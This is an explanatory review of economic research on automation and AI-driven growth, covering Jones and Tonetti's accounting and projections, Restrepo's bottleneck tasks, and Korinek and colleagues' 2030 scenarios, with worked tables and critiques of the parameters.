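Official statistics do not report any of these rates of improvement, so Jones and Tonetti infer them from the productivity of labor, C, which here includes general progress. It grew by 2.3% a year in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023. Part of this growth came from concentrating labor on fewer tasks, which adds x/(1 − σ) a year, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues. The rest is baseline growth. With their estimate of 1.7% for x and their preferred σ of 0.3,

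baseline growth = 2.3 − 1.7/0.7 = −0.1% a year

TFP grew by 1.2% a year and the capital share averaged 0.35, so

machine improvement − human improvement = (1.2 + 0.1)/0.35 = 3.7 points a year

Jones and Tonetti report 3.6 points, and the small difference probably comes from rounding. They find it plausible that people improved so little, because the official data already remove the effect of rising education. They point out that a college graduate without a computer today is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than one in 1950.

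They treat the 3.6 as a minimum because they assume that the tasks firms automate at any time use at least as much labor, on average, as the tasks people still do. If those tasks use more, automating them frees more labor for other work. Concentration then accounts for more of the growth in C, which makes baseline growth lower and the difference between machines and people larger.

Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing but not at complex calculations. When tasks are complements, people spend the most time on the tasks they are bad at, and by this logic machines would take over those tasks first. Jones and Tonetti say future research could test the assumption with data.

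### Dating automation with a language model

The automation rate, x, is the hardest input to measure, because nobody has kept records of when machines took over each task. Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool based on a language model, to search the literature. For each sector, it listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950. It then estimated the percentage of each task that machines did at intervals of about a decade. The automated share, β, is the simple average of these percentages over all tasks.

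For private business, β rises from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The part left to people falls from 67% to 19% over those 73 years, or by 1.7% a year.

Asking for tasks that existed in 1950 excludes kinds of work that people have taken up since. If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right that new tasks for people are important, β has risen more slowly than this method suggests. The prompt also includes an instruction not to neglect tasks that are now fully mechanized. This keeps the list from covering only present-day human work, but may lead the model to include too many tasks that machines have taken over. The published prompt for the car industry refers to "the fraction of farms" that have automated each task, apparently left over from the agriculture version.

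Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the prompts and repeat the exercise many times to calculate margins of error. They label the March 2026 version of the paper preliminary and warn that its numbers may change.

The productivity of capital, B, fell by about 1.0% a year in private business, which agrees with earlier work by Young. This evidence does not depend on the language model. Machines surely did not get worse at their tasks, but automation lowers B by spreading capital over more tasks, so the decline is good evidence of wider automation. It does not show how fast machines improved, because faster improvement combined with faster automation could produce the same decline.

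### What US growth would have been without further automation

Jones and Tonetti calculate how fast TFP would have grown if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, while machines, people and general technology still improved at their actual rates. This method counts the improvements that follow a task's switch from people to machines as part of automation's contribution. In private business, TFP growth would have been at least 87% lower.

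The second row of the first table shows why. Machines keep getting better at the one-third of tasks they did in 1950, so those tasks become cheaper and their share of spending shrinks. By 2023, the capital share is practically zero instead of 42%, and further improvements in machines hardly affect total costs.

Jones and Tonetti present this calculation as accounting. They acknowledge that inventors who could not automate new tasks would probably have redirected their research, perhaps toward tools that make people more productive, which would have reduced the loss. But slower TFP growth would also have reduced saving and investment, so output growth would have fallen more than the TFP figure suggests.

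The next table compares private business with three industries. "Machines' lead" is the rate of machine improvement minus the rate of human improvement. The figures for private business and agriculture assume that automation stops in 1950, and those for the other two industries assume that it stops in 1987. All rates are annual.

| Sector | TFP growth | Automation rate (x) | Baseline growth, at most | Machines' lead, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
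|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers and electronics, 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Retail trade, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 8.5 points | 50% |

Farms automated slightly faster than the private business sector as a whole, but automation accounts for far less of their growth in the calculation. This is partly because agriculture's capital share was already high, at 66% in 2021, and falls only to 13% without further automation. Agriculture also had baseline growth of up to 1.5% a year, which might include improvements such as better seeds.

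In computers and electronics, machines improved much faster than people, but the effect on growth was small compared with baseline growth of up to 9% a year. That baseline growth probably reflects improvements in the products themselves, since official statistics count a faster chip as more output. A computer factory could therefore record very rapid TFP growth without automating anything. Jones and Tonetti later use the 9.5-point lead of machines over people in this industry for their fastest projection, although the industry's products are very unusual.

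The retail figure looks surprisingly high for an industry that automated slowly. This is partly because the method divides by the capital share, which averages only 0.20 in retail. Dividing by 0.20 multiplies any error in TFP growth by five in the estimate of machines' lead. It multiplies an error in x by about seven, because the method also divides x by 1 − σ, or 0.7.

Much of the difference between 87% for private business and 50% for retail comes from the starting date. If automation stops in 1987, better machines reduce their own share of spending for 30 years, compared with 73 years if it stops in 1950. This helps explain why summaries of the research give different numbers. For example, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), notes on a February webinar with Jones and Tonetti, puts automation's contribution to past growth at "around half".

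### How fragile the estimates are

Jones and Tonetti repeat the calculation with other values of σ and with an automation rate half the language model's estimate. The table gives their results for private business.

| Assumptions | Baseline growth, at most | Machines' lead, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
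| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, x halved | 1.1% | 0.1 points | not reported |

Halving x almost eliminates machines' lead. In the software industry, the minimum lead turns negative, so people could have improved faster than machines. Jones and Tonetti do not report the lost growth for this case, but their formula gives an estimate. With a lead of 0.1 points and an average capital share of 0.35, the method can establish a loss for private business of at most 0.035 points a year, or about 3% of TFP growth.

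An error of this size is quite possible. If machines did 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%, x would be half as high, and nobody has an independent count that could rule this out. A mistaken assumption about how much labor newly automated tasks use would have the same effect. If they used only half as much as the average remaining task, automating them would free half as much labor, and the calculation would be the same as with x halved.

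The result for σ = 0.5 is hard to believe for a different reason. A loss of 134% means TFP would have fallen by about 0.4% a year without further automation, even if machines had improved at their actual pace. Baseline growth would have been −0.9% a year or lower. Jones and Tonetti mention two possible causes, either of which would have had to continue for seven decades: people becoming worse at their tasks, or the economy allocating its resources less and less efficiently.

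Yet 0.5 is a common choice for σ, and Jones and Tonetti used it in their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), where the 134% was their main result for private business. By March they had changed σ to 0.3, which lowered the figure to 87%. A lower automation rate would also have solved the problem. At σ = 0.5, baseline growth is about zero if x is 1.2%, and positive if x is lower. The implausible result therefore casts doubt on combining a σ of 0.5 with an x of 1.7%, but it does not show which value is wrong.

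The lower σ also makes the estimates more sensitive to errors in x. In the January slides, machines still had a lead of 1.2 points and automation still accounted for 45% of TFP growth when x was halved. With σ at 0.3, halving x nearly eliminates both the lead and automation's share of growth.

Jones and Liu's estimates for manufacturing also suggest that machines improved slowly. They inferred both the automated share and the productivity of machines from industry data, assuming that nothing else raised productivity. As Jones and Tonetti note, the resulting series for machine productivity shows little growth since 1960. In Jones and Tonetti's estimates for the car industry, machines improved at least 5.5 percentage points a year faster than people between 1987 and 2017, or 1.4 points if x is halved. The two studies cover different industries and periods, and they also measure automation differently.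 A reliable history of when machines took over particular tasks would help to resolve the difference in method, and would probably narrow the range for automation's contribution more than another estimate of σ would.

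## When a task left to people limits growth and when it does not

In a CES model with σ below 1, any group of tasks that people keep permanently eventually caps output. With other production functions, output can grow without limit even if people keep some tasks forever. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, defines this difference and works out what happens to growth and wages once machines can do every kind of work.

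### Bottleneck and supplementary tasks

Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the task's quantity or marginal product does too. All other tasks are supplementary. Output can grow without limit even if the quantity of a supplementary task stays the same and its marginal product stays bounded.

The table compares three ways of combining two tasks. Machines do more and more of task 1, while people always supply one unit of task 2. Each cell gives output, with the marginal product of task 2 in parentheses.

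| Units of task 1 | 2X₁X₂/(X₁+X₂) | √(X₁X₂) | X₁ + 2X₁X₂/(X₁+X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.5) | 1 (0.5) | 2 (0.5) |
| 100 | 1.98 (1.96) | 10 (5) | 102 (1.96) |
| 10,000 | 2.00 (2.00) | 100 (50) | 10,002 (2.00) |

The function 2X₁X₂/(X₁+X₂) is the earlier CES example with σ = ½. Its cap of 2 rises only if people do more of task 2, so task 2 is a bottleneck. Task 2 is also a bottleneck in the Cobb-Douglas function √(X₁X₂), where output has no cap, because the marginal product of task 2 grows without limit. In the last column, task 2 is supplementary because output rises almost one for one with task 1, and an extra unit of task 2 never adds more than 2 to output.

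A bottleneck in Restrepo's sense does not always cap output. In a CES function, every task is a bottleneck at any finite σ, even one above 1. At σ = 2, the marginal product of task 2 rises from 0.5 to 25 as task 1 grows from 1 unit to 10,000, although task 2's share of spending falls to 1%. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast by Benzell and Fradkin about the paper, Benzell equates bottlenecks with a σ of 1 or less. That rule identifies the tasks that keep a share of income, but Restrepo's definition also includes tasks whose share shrinks toward zero.

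Fradkin adds that people at the conference where Restrepo presented the paper wanted a word other than "bottleneck", which usually suggests a small step in an existing process that still needs a person. Restrepo's examples are much larger: energy, food and shelter, logistics, science and national security. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges. He offers both lists as illustrations and does not test them with data.

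### When computing power can do all work

Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. For each task, a finite amount of computing power can then match one unit of human work. He also assumes that total computing power grows without limit. For physical work, computing power includes the energy that machines need. Where people value a human touch, as in therapy, he assumes that enough extra computing power can make up for its absence.

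Under these assumptions, machines eventually take on every bottleneck task. Firms could always spread computing power evenly over all tasks, so output can grow at least in proportion to computing power. If people alone did a bottleneck task, its quantity would stay limited and its marginal product would grow without limit. Computing power would eventually add more to output in that task than in its other uses, so firms would move some of it there. The argument fails if no finite amount of computing power can do even one of the bottleneck tasks.

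The result seems to conflict with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which suggests that people and machines should specialize. Restrepo replies in the slides *We Wont Be Missed* that an economy gains little from more bread if the amount of wine stays the same. Ricardo's theory also allows a large enough country to produce both goods itself, and the machines correspond to that country here.

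People can keep a supplementary task if automating it takes enough computing power. In the last column of the table, suppose one unit of computing power does one unit of task 1, which adds about 1 to output. If a unit of task 2 takes 5 units of computing power, a firm that automated it would give up about 5 units of output from task 1 to gain at most 2. People therefore keep task 2, but they earn only 2 per unit, and their wage can never reach 5 because firms would then automate the task.

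Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output becomes linear in computing power and labor. Take the function √(X₁X₂) with one worker, and suppose a unit of task 1 takes 1 unit of computing power and a unit of task 2 takes 4. As long as computing power, Q, is below 4, the worker does all of task 2 and output is √Q. Above 4, machines do some of task 2 as well. The worker now saves 4 units of computing power, so the economy produces as much as it would with Q + 4 units and no worker. Dividing these equally between the tasks gives

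Y = (Q + 4)/4 = Q/4 + 1

Labor and computing power no longer multiply each other, and in the long run output grows as fast as computing power. This result assumes constant returns to scale, with labor and computing power as the only inputs. If production also needed a scarce mineral, doubling labor and computing power would not double output.

The worker in this example earns 1 however large Q becomes, because 4 units of computing power add 4 × ¼ = 1 to output. The labor share is 4/(Q + 4), which falls from 50% when Q is 4 to about 4% when Q is 100, and tends to zero as Q grows. Supplementary work cannot prevent this decline in Restrepo's model, since wages for that work stay below the cost of automating it. The result also requires computing power to grow faster than the number of people.

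### How soon the labor share would fall

Benzell and Fradkin object that we may learn little about the next hundred years from a result about the infinitely distant future. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On these figures, eight billion brains have roughly 100,000 to 10 million times the capacity of all computers. If workers earn at most the value of the computing power that could replace them, the labor share can still be close to 100% today.

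Computers would need nine times the capacity of all human brains for the limit on the labor share to fall to 10%. Between 1980 and 2007, computing capacity grew about a thousandfold. At that pace, the limit would reach 10% in roughly 50 to 70 years and 1% in 60 to 80 years. Benzell gives less than a 10% chance that the share will fall below 1% within a century of AGI. That forecast is hard to reconcile with Restrepo's assumptions unless computing capacity grows more slowly or some human work keeps gaining value as the economy grows.

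Benzell's example of such work is a Jewish ritual in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. He argues that a machine, by definition, cannot receive the payment. But five coins per child would become a negligible share of a growing economy unless the price of silver rose as fast as output.

In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether computing power will keep growing so quickly. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Better algorithms can make up for slower chips, and between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. But Thompson and colleagues expect algorithms to reach theoretical limits too. If computing power stopped growing, people could keep doing even bottleneck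 tasks that require a finite but very large amount of computing power to automate.

### Tasks that machines cannot take over

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that machines could replace athletes, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement, but they show that growth may not require replacing them. Tasks can be imperfect substitutes and still all be supplementary. In one such production function, a unit of either task alone produces 1 unit of output, and a unit of each together produces 3. If people kept one of the tasks forever, output would still grow without limit through the other. Thompson and colleagues therefore propose a looser definition of AGI, which requires machines to do only enough tasks for output to grow indefinitely.

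In the slides, Restrepo agrees that art and sports have value because people perform them, but finds it hard to see them as bottlenecks. They compete with entertainment made by AI, and their value depends on the culture. An American football star, he says, would be poor in Colombia. Even an art form that everyone considered infinitely valuable would raise wages only for the few people who could perform it.

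Physical work is a more serious possibility. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) assumes that some physical bottlenecks would take infinite compute to automate, for example because robots run into limits on energy or reaction time. The next table shows how this assumption changes the Cobb-Douglas example with one worker.

| Computing power | Output if machines can do task 2 | Wage | Output if only people can do task 2 | Wage |
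|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 26 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2,501 | 1 | 100 | 50 |

If only people can do task 2, output grows half as fast as computing power and the labor share stays at 50%. With 10,000 units of computing power, the economy produces 96% less than it would with full automation, but the worker earns 50 times as much. Output still has no cap, because Bara's main result also uses a Cobb-Douglas function. If σ is below 1, leaving task 2 to people caps output again, and the labor share approaches 100%.

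Bara also simulates a physical task that requires a very large but finite amount of computing to automate. In the simulation, machines can do all the cognitive work after about 12 years and all the physical work after 92. These dates are unreliable because the example treats a world capacity of 10²² operations per second as if it were 10²² per year, and its workforce is only about 500,000 people. With the units corrected and 3.5 billion workers, the same method gives about 50 years for physical work and implies that today's computers could already do all the cognitive work. The correction doesn't change Bara's conclusion that a large computing requirement delays automation but prevents it only if the requirement is infinite.

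### Automated tasks that physical laws hold back

A task can also remain a bottleneck after machines have taken it over completely. Aghion and colleagues compare computing with power generation. Computers became about 10¹¹ times faster between 1943 and 2016, but power plants have improved only modestly. Carnot's theorem limits the share of heat that an engine can turn into useful work. A plant that already converts 40% of its heat into electricity could improve by at most a factor of 2.5, even if it wasted nothing.

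If a superintelligent AI made some tasks infinitely productive, output would depend on the tasks the AI could not improve. Aghion and colleagues suggest that computing may already illustrate this, since its enormous progress has not sped up economic growth. Jones similarly notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

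However, people can still build more power plants after efficiency reaches its limit. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that growth could continue in this way if machines did all the remaining tasks cheaply. In the earlier example, where machines do everything and people save 20% of output, growth is 15%. If physical laws let capital become at most 2.5 times as productive, growth could rise to at most 45%. A limit on efficiency therefore rules out growth that accelerates forever, but allows very fast growth.

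Output is capped only if the quantity of some essential input cannot grow. Korinek and Suh name land, space, minerals and solar radiation as candidates. Computer chips and the factories that make them may be scarce for a while, but people can build more of both. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without limit. This assumption also covers the energy that computing uses, so it rules out a permanent energy shortage.

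### Whether there is a hardest task

Restrepo's list of tasks is finite and each task needs a finite amount of computing, so one task must be the hardest to automate. Korinek and Suh consider cases with and without an upper limit on difficulty. With no limit, people always have some tasks left, and wages can rise forever if capital keeps up with automation, as in the earlier example with a constant x.

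The main argument for an upper limit is that the human brain has finite computing capacity. New occupations would not necessarily remove this limit because, in Korinek and Suh's view, they combine basic mental steps that people already perform. For example, the new job of writing instructions for a chatbot combines the old skills of deciding what one wants, reading the answer and judging it.

In their scenarios with an upper limit, machines can do 61% of tasks at the start and all of them after 5 or 20 years, the two ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. The automated share rises by the same number of percentage points each year, about 2 in the slower scenario. Because fewer tasks remain each year, the automation rate, x, keeps increasing, and capital cannot keep pace with it. In the slower scenario, x rises from 5% a year at the start to 10% when a fifth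 of all tasks remain and 50% with two years left.

In the simulation, wages collapse before machines can do every task. The economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker, so labor stops being scarcer than capital once machines can do 4.6/5.6, or 82%, of tasks. In the five-year scenario, machines reach that point in a little under three years, and wages collapse after about three. The starting values imply an initial wage of about 1.4. The wage falls to what a unit of capital earns, which is 0.5 in the calibration, so workers lose almost two thirds of their pay. More saving can delay the collapse, but it cannot keep wages above this level once machines can do every task.

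Restrepo, by contrast, proves that AGI cannot reduce total wages. The two results are compatible because he compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage after full automation is the same as with no automation. Workers today start from a higher wage because machines already do many tasks and labor is scarce in the rest. Thompson and colleagues therefore think it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

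In the proof, Restrepo imagines a group of workers who leave for a zone without AGI and produce there as before. Benzell objects that machines might already have used up the resources these workers would need. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if other inputs are scarce, but expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

Society could also reserve some jobs for people even after machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Like slowing automation, reserving enough jobs would keep wages rising but lower output, because σ is below 1 in their model and every task is a bottleneck. Restrepo classifies judges' work as supplementary. If he is right, human judges would not hold back growth, but their wages would not keep rising with output either. Korinek and Suh also question how long such jobs would last.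 If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it could become hard to justify leaving verdicts to people.

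## Simulations of future growth with gradual automation

Growth over the next few decades depends more on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks than on whether people keep some tasks forever, which matters most for the distant future. Simulated growth rates vary widely. In the slower of two projections by Jones and Tonetti, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the fastest scenario from Korinek and colleagues, it reaches 15% by 2030. Both papers treat tasks as complements, and Charles Jones co-wrote both.

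### How research speeds up automation

Jones and Tonetti extend the model behind their historical accounting by adding research. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which adds to a stock of ideas. Their idea production function amounts to

growth rate of ideas = constant × research spending / (stock of ideas)³

The cube means ideas get harder to find. Once the stock of ideas has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research spending.

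Ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. In the calibration for the whole private business sector, a 1% increase in ideas makes machines 4.1% better at every task and people 0.5% better. Better machines and higher wages both lead firms to automate more tasks. Automation raises output, which pays for more research.

The model has no separate list of tasks for research, because research uses the same output as everything else. Automating the production of goods therefore also automates the production of ideas. The model leaves out bottlenecks specific to research, which the next section discusses.

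The simulations also need a ranking of tasks by how good machines are at them. Jones and Tonetti choose one that roughly reproduces the automated share and the capital share since 1950. Toward the hard end of the ranking, the number of tasks left to people halves each time machines become about 15 times cheaper relative to labor. If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and wages rise 2% a year faster than the rental price of capital, each halving takes almost 50 years, but the halvings come faster as growth speeds up.

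### Three endings with the same beginning

History does not show how good machines will be at the very last tasks, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities.

| Tasks left to people | Capital share in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None after a finite time | 100% | Explosive |
| Ever fewer, but always some | About 36% | Balanced or explosive |
| 3% permanently | 0% | Falls to 0.5% a year |

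The 0.5% is the assumed rate of human improvement. Jones and Tonetti chose it by what they call introspection, guided by their low historical estimates.

With the business-sector calibration, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Whether some tasks will always need people therefore hardly affects this forecast for the 21st century. Decades of growth data would also not be enough to tell which path the economy is on.

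### When growth explodes

In the middle case, the outcome depends on an index of increasing returns, Φ. It measures how much additional output a 1% rise in output produces through research.

In the business-sector calibration, 1% more output pays for 1% more research, which eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of a percent. A full 1% more ideas would raise output per person by 2.9%. Better people account for 0.5 points of this and better machines for the rest, including the extra capital that people accumulate as they become richer. The index is therefore

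Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 4.13 × capital share / labor share) = 0.95

Each 1% of extra output leads to another 0.95%, then 0.90%, and so on. Because Φ is below 1, the rounds shrink and growth eventually settles at

long-run growth of output per person = population growth × Φ/(1 − Φ)

If Φ is above 1, each round is larger than the one before, and growth explodes even with a constant population. If Φ is exactly 1, growth is steady when the population is constant and explodes when the population grows.

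If the population grows by 1% a year forever, the formula gives long-run growth of 19% a year. This counts as balanced growth, although it is almost ten times the historical rate. The economy approaches this rate so slowly that growth is still below 3% in 2075. If the population instead grows by 0.33% a year, the rate at which Korinek and colleagues expect the labor force to grow, the formula gives about 6%.

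A Φ of 0.95 is too close to 1 to show whether growth would explode. With the other numbers unchanged, Φ passes 1 if the capital share settles at 38% instead of 36%, and the actual share in 2023 was 42%. The parameters as printed imply a long-run capital share of 41%, which would make Φ 1.13. They match the 36% share and the values of Φ that Jones and Tonetti report only if two parameters in the ranking of tasks have been swapped.

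Jones and Tonetti also connect Φ to quantities that are easier to observe:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / GDP growth

With human improvement at 0.5%, an automation rate, x, of 1.7%, σ at 0.3 and initial GDP growth of 3%, this gives about 1. Raising σ to 0.5 gives 1.3, which is well into the explosive range. Halving x instead gives 0.57 and long-run growth of only 1.3% a year, less than today's. The forecast therefore depends as much as the history did on the language model's estimate of how fast firms automated tasks in the past.

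### The two calibrations

Jones and Tonetti run the model with two rates of machine improvement. The rate from the private business sector represents AI as a continuation of past automation, while the rate from the computer industry represents it as a break with the past. The table gives the results from the March 29, 2026 version of the paper.

| | Business sector | Computer sector |
|---|---|---|
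| Machine improvement minus human improvement | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | Only if machines take over every task, and not this century | Before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Φ shows whether growth will explode but not when. Even at a Φ of 2, growth takes about 40 years to explode, because machines must first take over nearly all of the tasks people still do.

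The computer-sector simulation starts in 2020, and its growth rate reaches around 5% by 2026, much faster than the real economy has grown. The dates make more sense as years counted from when machines everywhere start improving as quickly as they did in the computer industry. If that happened in 2027, the simulation would reach infinite income in the 2060s.

For the business sector, Jones and Tonetti write that income in 2060 will be 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. But if growth rises gradually from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, the gain in 2060 is about half as large, so the 13% probably refers to 2075.

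The numbers have changed with each version. In Jones and Tonetti's January 15 paper, output was 19% above its trend by 2060, and growth eventually reached at least 5% in every scenario. Returns were also above the explosive threshold, which is consistent with the σ of 0.5 in their slides that month. Jones's May 1 slides show slightly faster growth than the March paper in the business-sector case. Growth is much faster in the computer-sector case, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", at 13.0% in 2040 compared with 9.6% in the March paper.

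σ may have changed again too. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who discusses a later version of the paper, gives it as 0.2. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports from Jones's summer essay that replacing half of all economic inputs would raise GDP by 19%. The formula for free tasks gives that result at a σ of 0.2. However, it also gives 19% for a third of GDP at a σ of 0.3, so the blog may have confused half of labor with half of all inputs. A lower σ on its own would slow growth, so if it did fall to 0.2, other parameters must have changed as well to make the newer projections faster.

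### Scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios in September 2026. They assume how much work AI will do by 2030 and how much cheaper it will make that work, then calculate the consequences with σ set to 0.5. They don't derive the pace of automation from research or history. The table gives the main inputs and results, with work measured by its share of all wages before AI.

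| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of it that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
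| GDP growth over the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI can affect 14% of work and people use it for a tenth of that. They diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek and colleagues place the modest scenario slightly above an estimate by Acemoglu, and the substantial one close to forecasts that banks and consultants published in 2023.

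The first four inputs describe how far AI advances, while the next two describe how far it replaces people instead of helping them. The paper's equations can separate the two effects. The next table combines the modest and extreme values and gives the resulting increase in GDP, assuming workers can change occupations freely.

| | AI does half of its work alone, with some new human tasks | AI does 90% of its work alone, with no new human tasks |
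|---|---|---|
| Modest advance in AI | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Extreme advance in AI | 24% | 43% |

The advance in AI has by far the larger effect. More replacement also raises GDP, because firms can add capital but not people. In the full model, slow-moving wages and difficult job searches reduce the 43% to 32%.

The supply of capital matters almost as much as these frictions. In the main version, investors supply 3% more capital when its rental price rises by 1%. If they supply only 1% more, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% above the no-AI path. If they supply any amount at the old price, GDP is 43% above that path.

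The scenarios also imply automation rates that can be compared with Jones and Tonetti's. Between mid-2026 and January 2030, AI takes over an average of about 0.4% of the remaining human work each year in the modest scenario, 2.4% in the substantial one and 9% in the extreme one. Jones and Tonetti start from 1.7% in their business-sector case and about 4% in their computer-sector case. In the extreme scenario, automation is therefore about five times as fast as the historical business-sector rate, and each automated task immediately becomes much cheaper.

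In the model, AI only affects cognitive work, which makes up 62% of employment, so growth of 15% a year would end once AI had taken over most of that work. Korinek and colleagues stop their simulations at 2030 largely because they leave out robots. The model also has only one final product, so it cannot capture shifts in consumer spending. The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas base a case against double-digit growth on those shifts.

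Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults to find out which scenario the public expects, then ran the answers through the model. In the median result, GDP in 2030 is 8.6% above the no-AI path, close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the gain ranges from 3% to 19%. The survey did not ask people to forecast GDP, so these results reflect their beliefs about AI's abilities and use.

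The authors work at Anthropic, which Jones joined from Stanford. Anthropic develops Claude, so it has an interest in AI appearing important. However, the paper assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, and an online version lets readers change the inputs. The estimate of how much work AI can currently affect comes from data on Claude use, which the paper describes as a proxy for AI use in general.

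### Why AI in research adds so little by 2030

In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI also speeds up research, but this raises labor productivity by well under 1% in every scenario. Research receives a share of GDP that does not depend on AI, so if AI makes GDP 5% larger, research spending is also 5% larger, and productivity growth rises from 1% a year to at most 1.05%. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. If the larger research budget continued for decades, the difference would eventually reach about 10%.

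The short horizon explains part of the contrast with Jones and Tonetti. The rest arises because new ideas in this model make workers more productive at every task but do not automate anything. In the long run, 1% more output therefore leads, through research, to only about 0.35% more output, compared with 0.95% in Jones and Tonetti's business-sector case. The two papers make similar assumptions about how hard ideas are to find, so almost all of this difference comes from whether ideas lead to more automation.

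Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. The assumed productivity gains already include any gains from AI improving itself. Researchers can use the model to study the effects of large gains of this kind, but not to predict whether they will occur.

### Automation that depends on computing power

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, allows much faster growth. Korinek and colleagues cite it as one of the benchmarks for their extreme scenario. It connects investment in computing power, progress in hardware and software, and the automation of tasks, three processes that the other two models leave out or combine.

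In *GATE*, AI can do more tasks as its effective computing power grows, which happens when investors buy more chips and when research improves chips and algorithms. Automation makes computing power more valuable, so investors buy more of it, although adjustment costs limit how quickly they can add it. By contrast, Jones and Tonetti fix investment at 20% of output, however profitable machines become.

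Users of the online version can choose how strongly tasks complement each other and how much computing power would be enough to automate all of them. The second choice largely determines the date of full automation. If full automation takes 10 billion times as much effective computing power as AI uses now, and the amount AI uses grows tenfold every year, machines could do every task after 10 years. If it takes only 10 million times as much, they could do so after seven.

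At Jones and Tonetti's historical automation rate of 1.7% a year, people's share of tasks would take about 170 years to fall from 19% to 1%. Automation accelerates in their simulations, so the fall takes less time, but still far longer than in the example. Tasks can be complements in both models, but in *GATE* the remaining human tasks may hold back growth for only a few years. After that, the economy can expand by producing more machines.

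Neither approach uses a direct measurement of how fast AI will automate the economy. No one knows how much computing power would be needed to automate every task, or whether more of it could make up for clumsy robots. Jones and Tonetti avoid that problem by using historical data, but those data end in 2023 at the latest, before AI could have affected them much.

### Objections to calibrating on the past

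In a March 11 post responding to the January version, Coey accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. Coey suggests, among other things, that AI could change research itself and slow the rate at which ideas become harder to find, for example by helping scientists combine earlier work. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, a modest change of this kind has a large effect. If doubling the stock of ideas multiplied the research needed for further growth by four instead of eight, Φ in the business-sector case would rise from 0.95 to 1.43.

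Another objection is that ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks by the same proportion, while real companies have strong incentives to work on the bottlenecks. Aiming research at the hardest tasks would make the ranking of tasks less steep. If halving the tasks left to people required machines to become 11 times cheaper instead of 15, Φ would be 1.13. But research on the hardest tasks leaves less research for the others, so machines might improve more slowly on average.

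Both changes would eventually lead to an explosion but might not bring it much closer. The computer-sector case has a higher Φ than either, and its explosion still takes four decades. How fast machines improve affects growth by 2040 more than whether Φ is slightly above or below 1.

Coey also points out that people and machines never work together on a task in the model. In the model, a computer cannot make a nurse better at nursing, so people's slow improvement of 0.5% a year limits growth if some tasks always need them. If AI tools raised that rate to 2%, the economy in which 3% of tasks always need people would eventually grow by 2% a year instead of 0.5%. Korinek and colleagues include AI that helps workers, but only until 2030.

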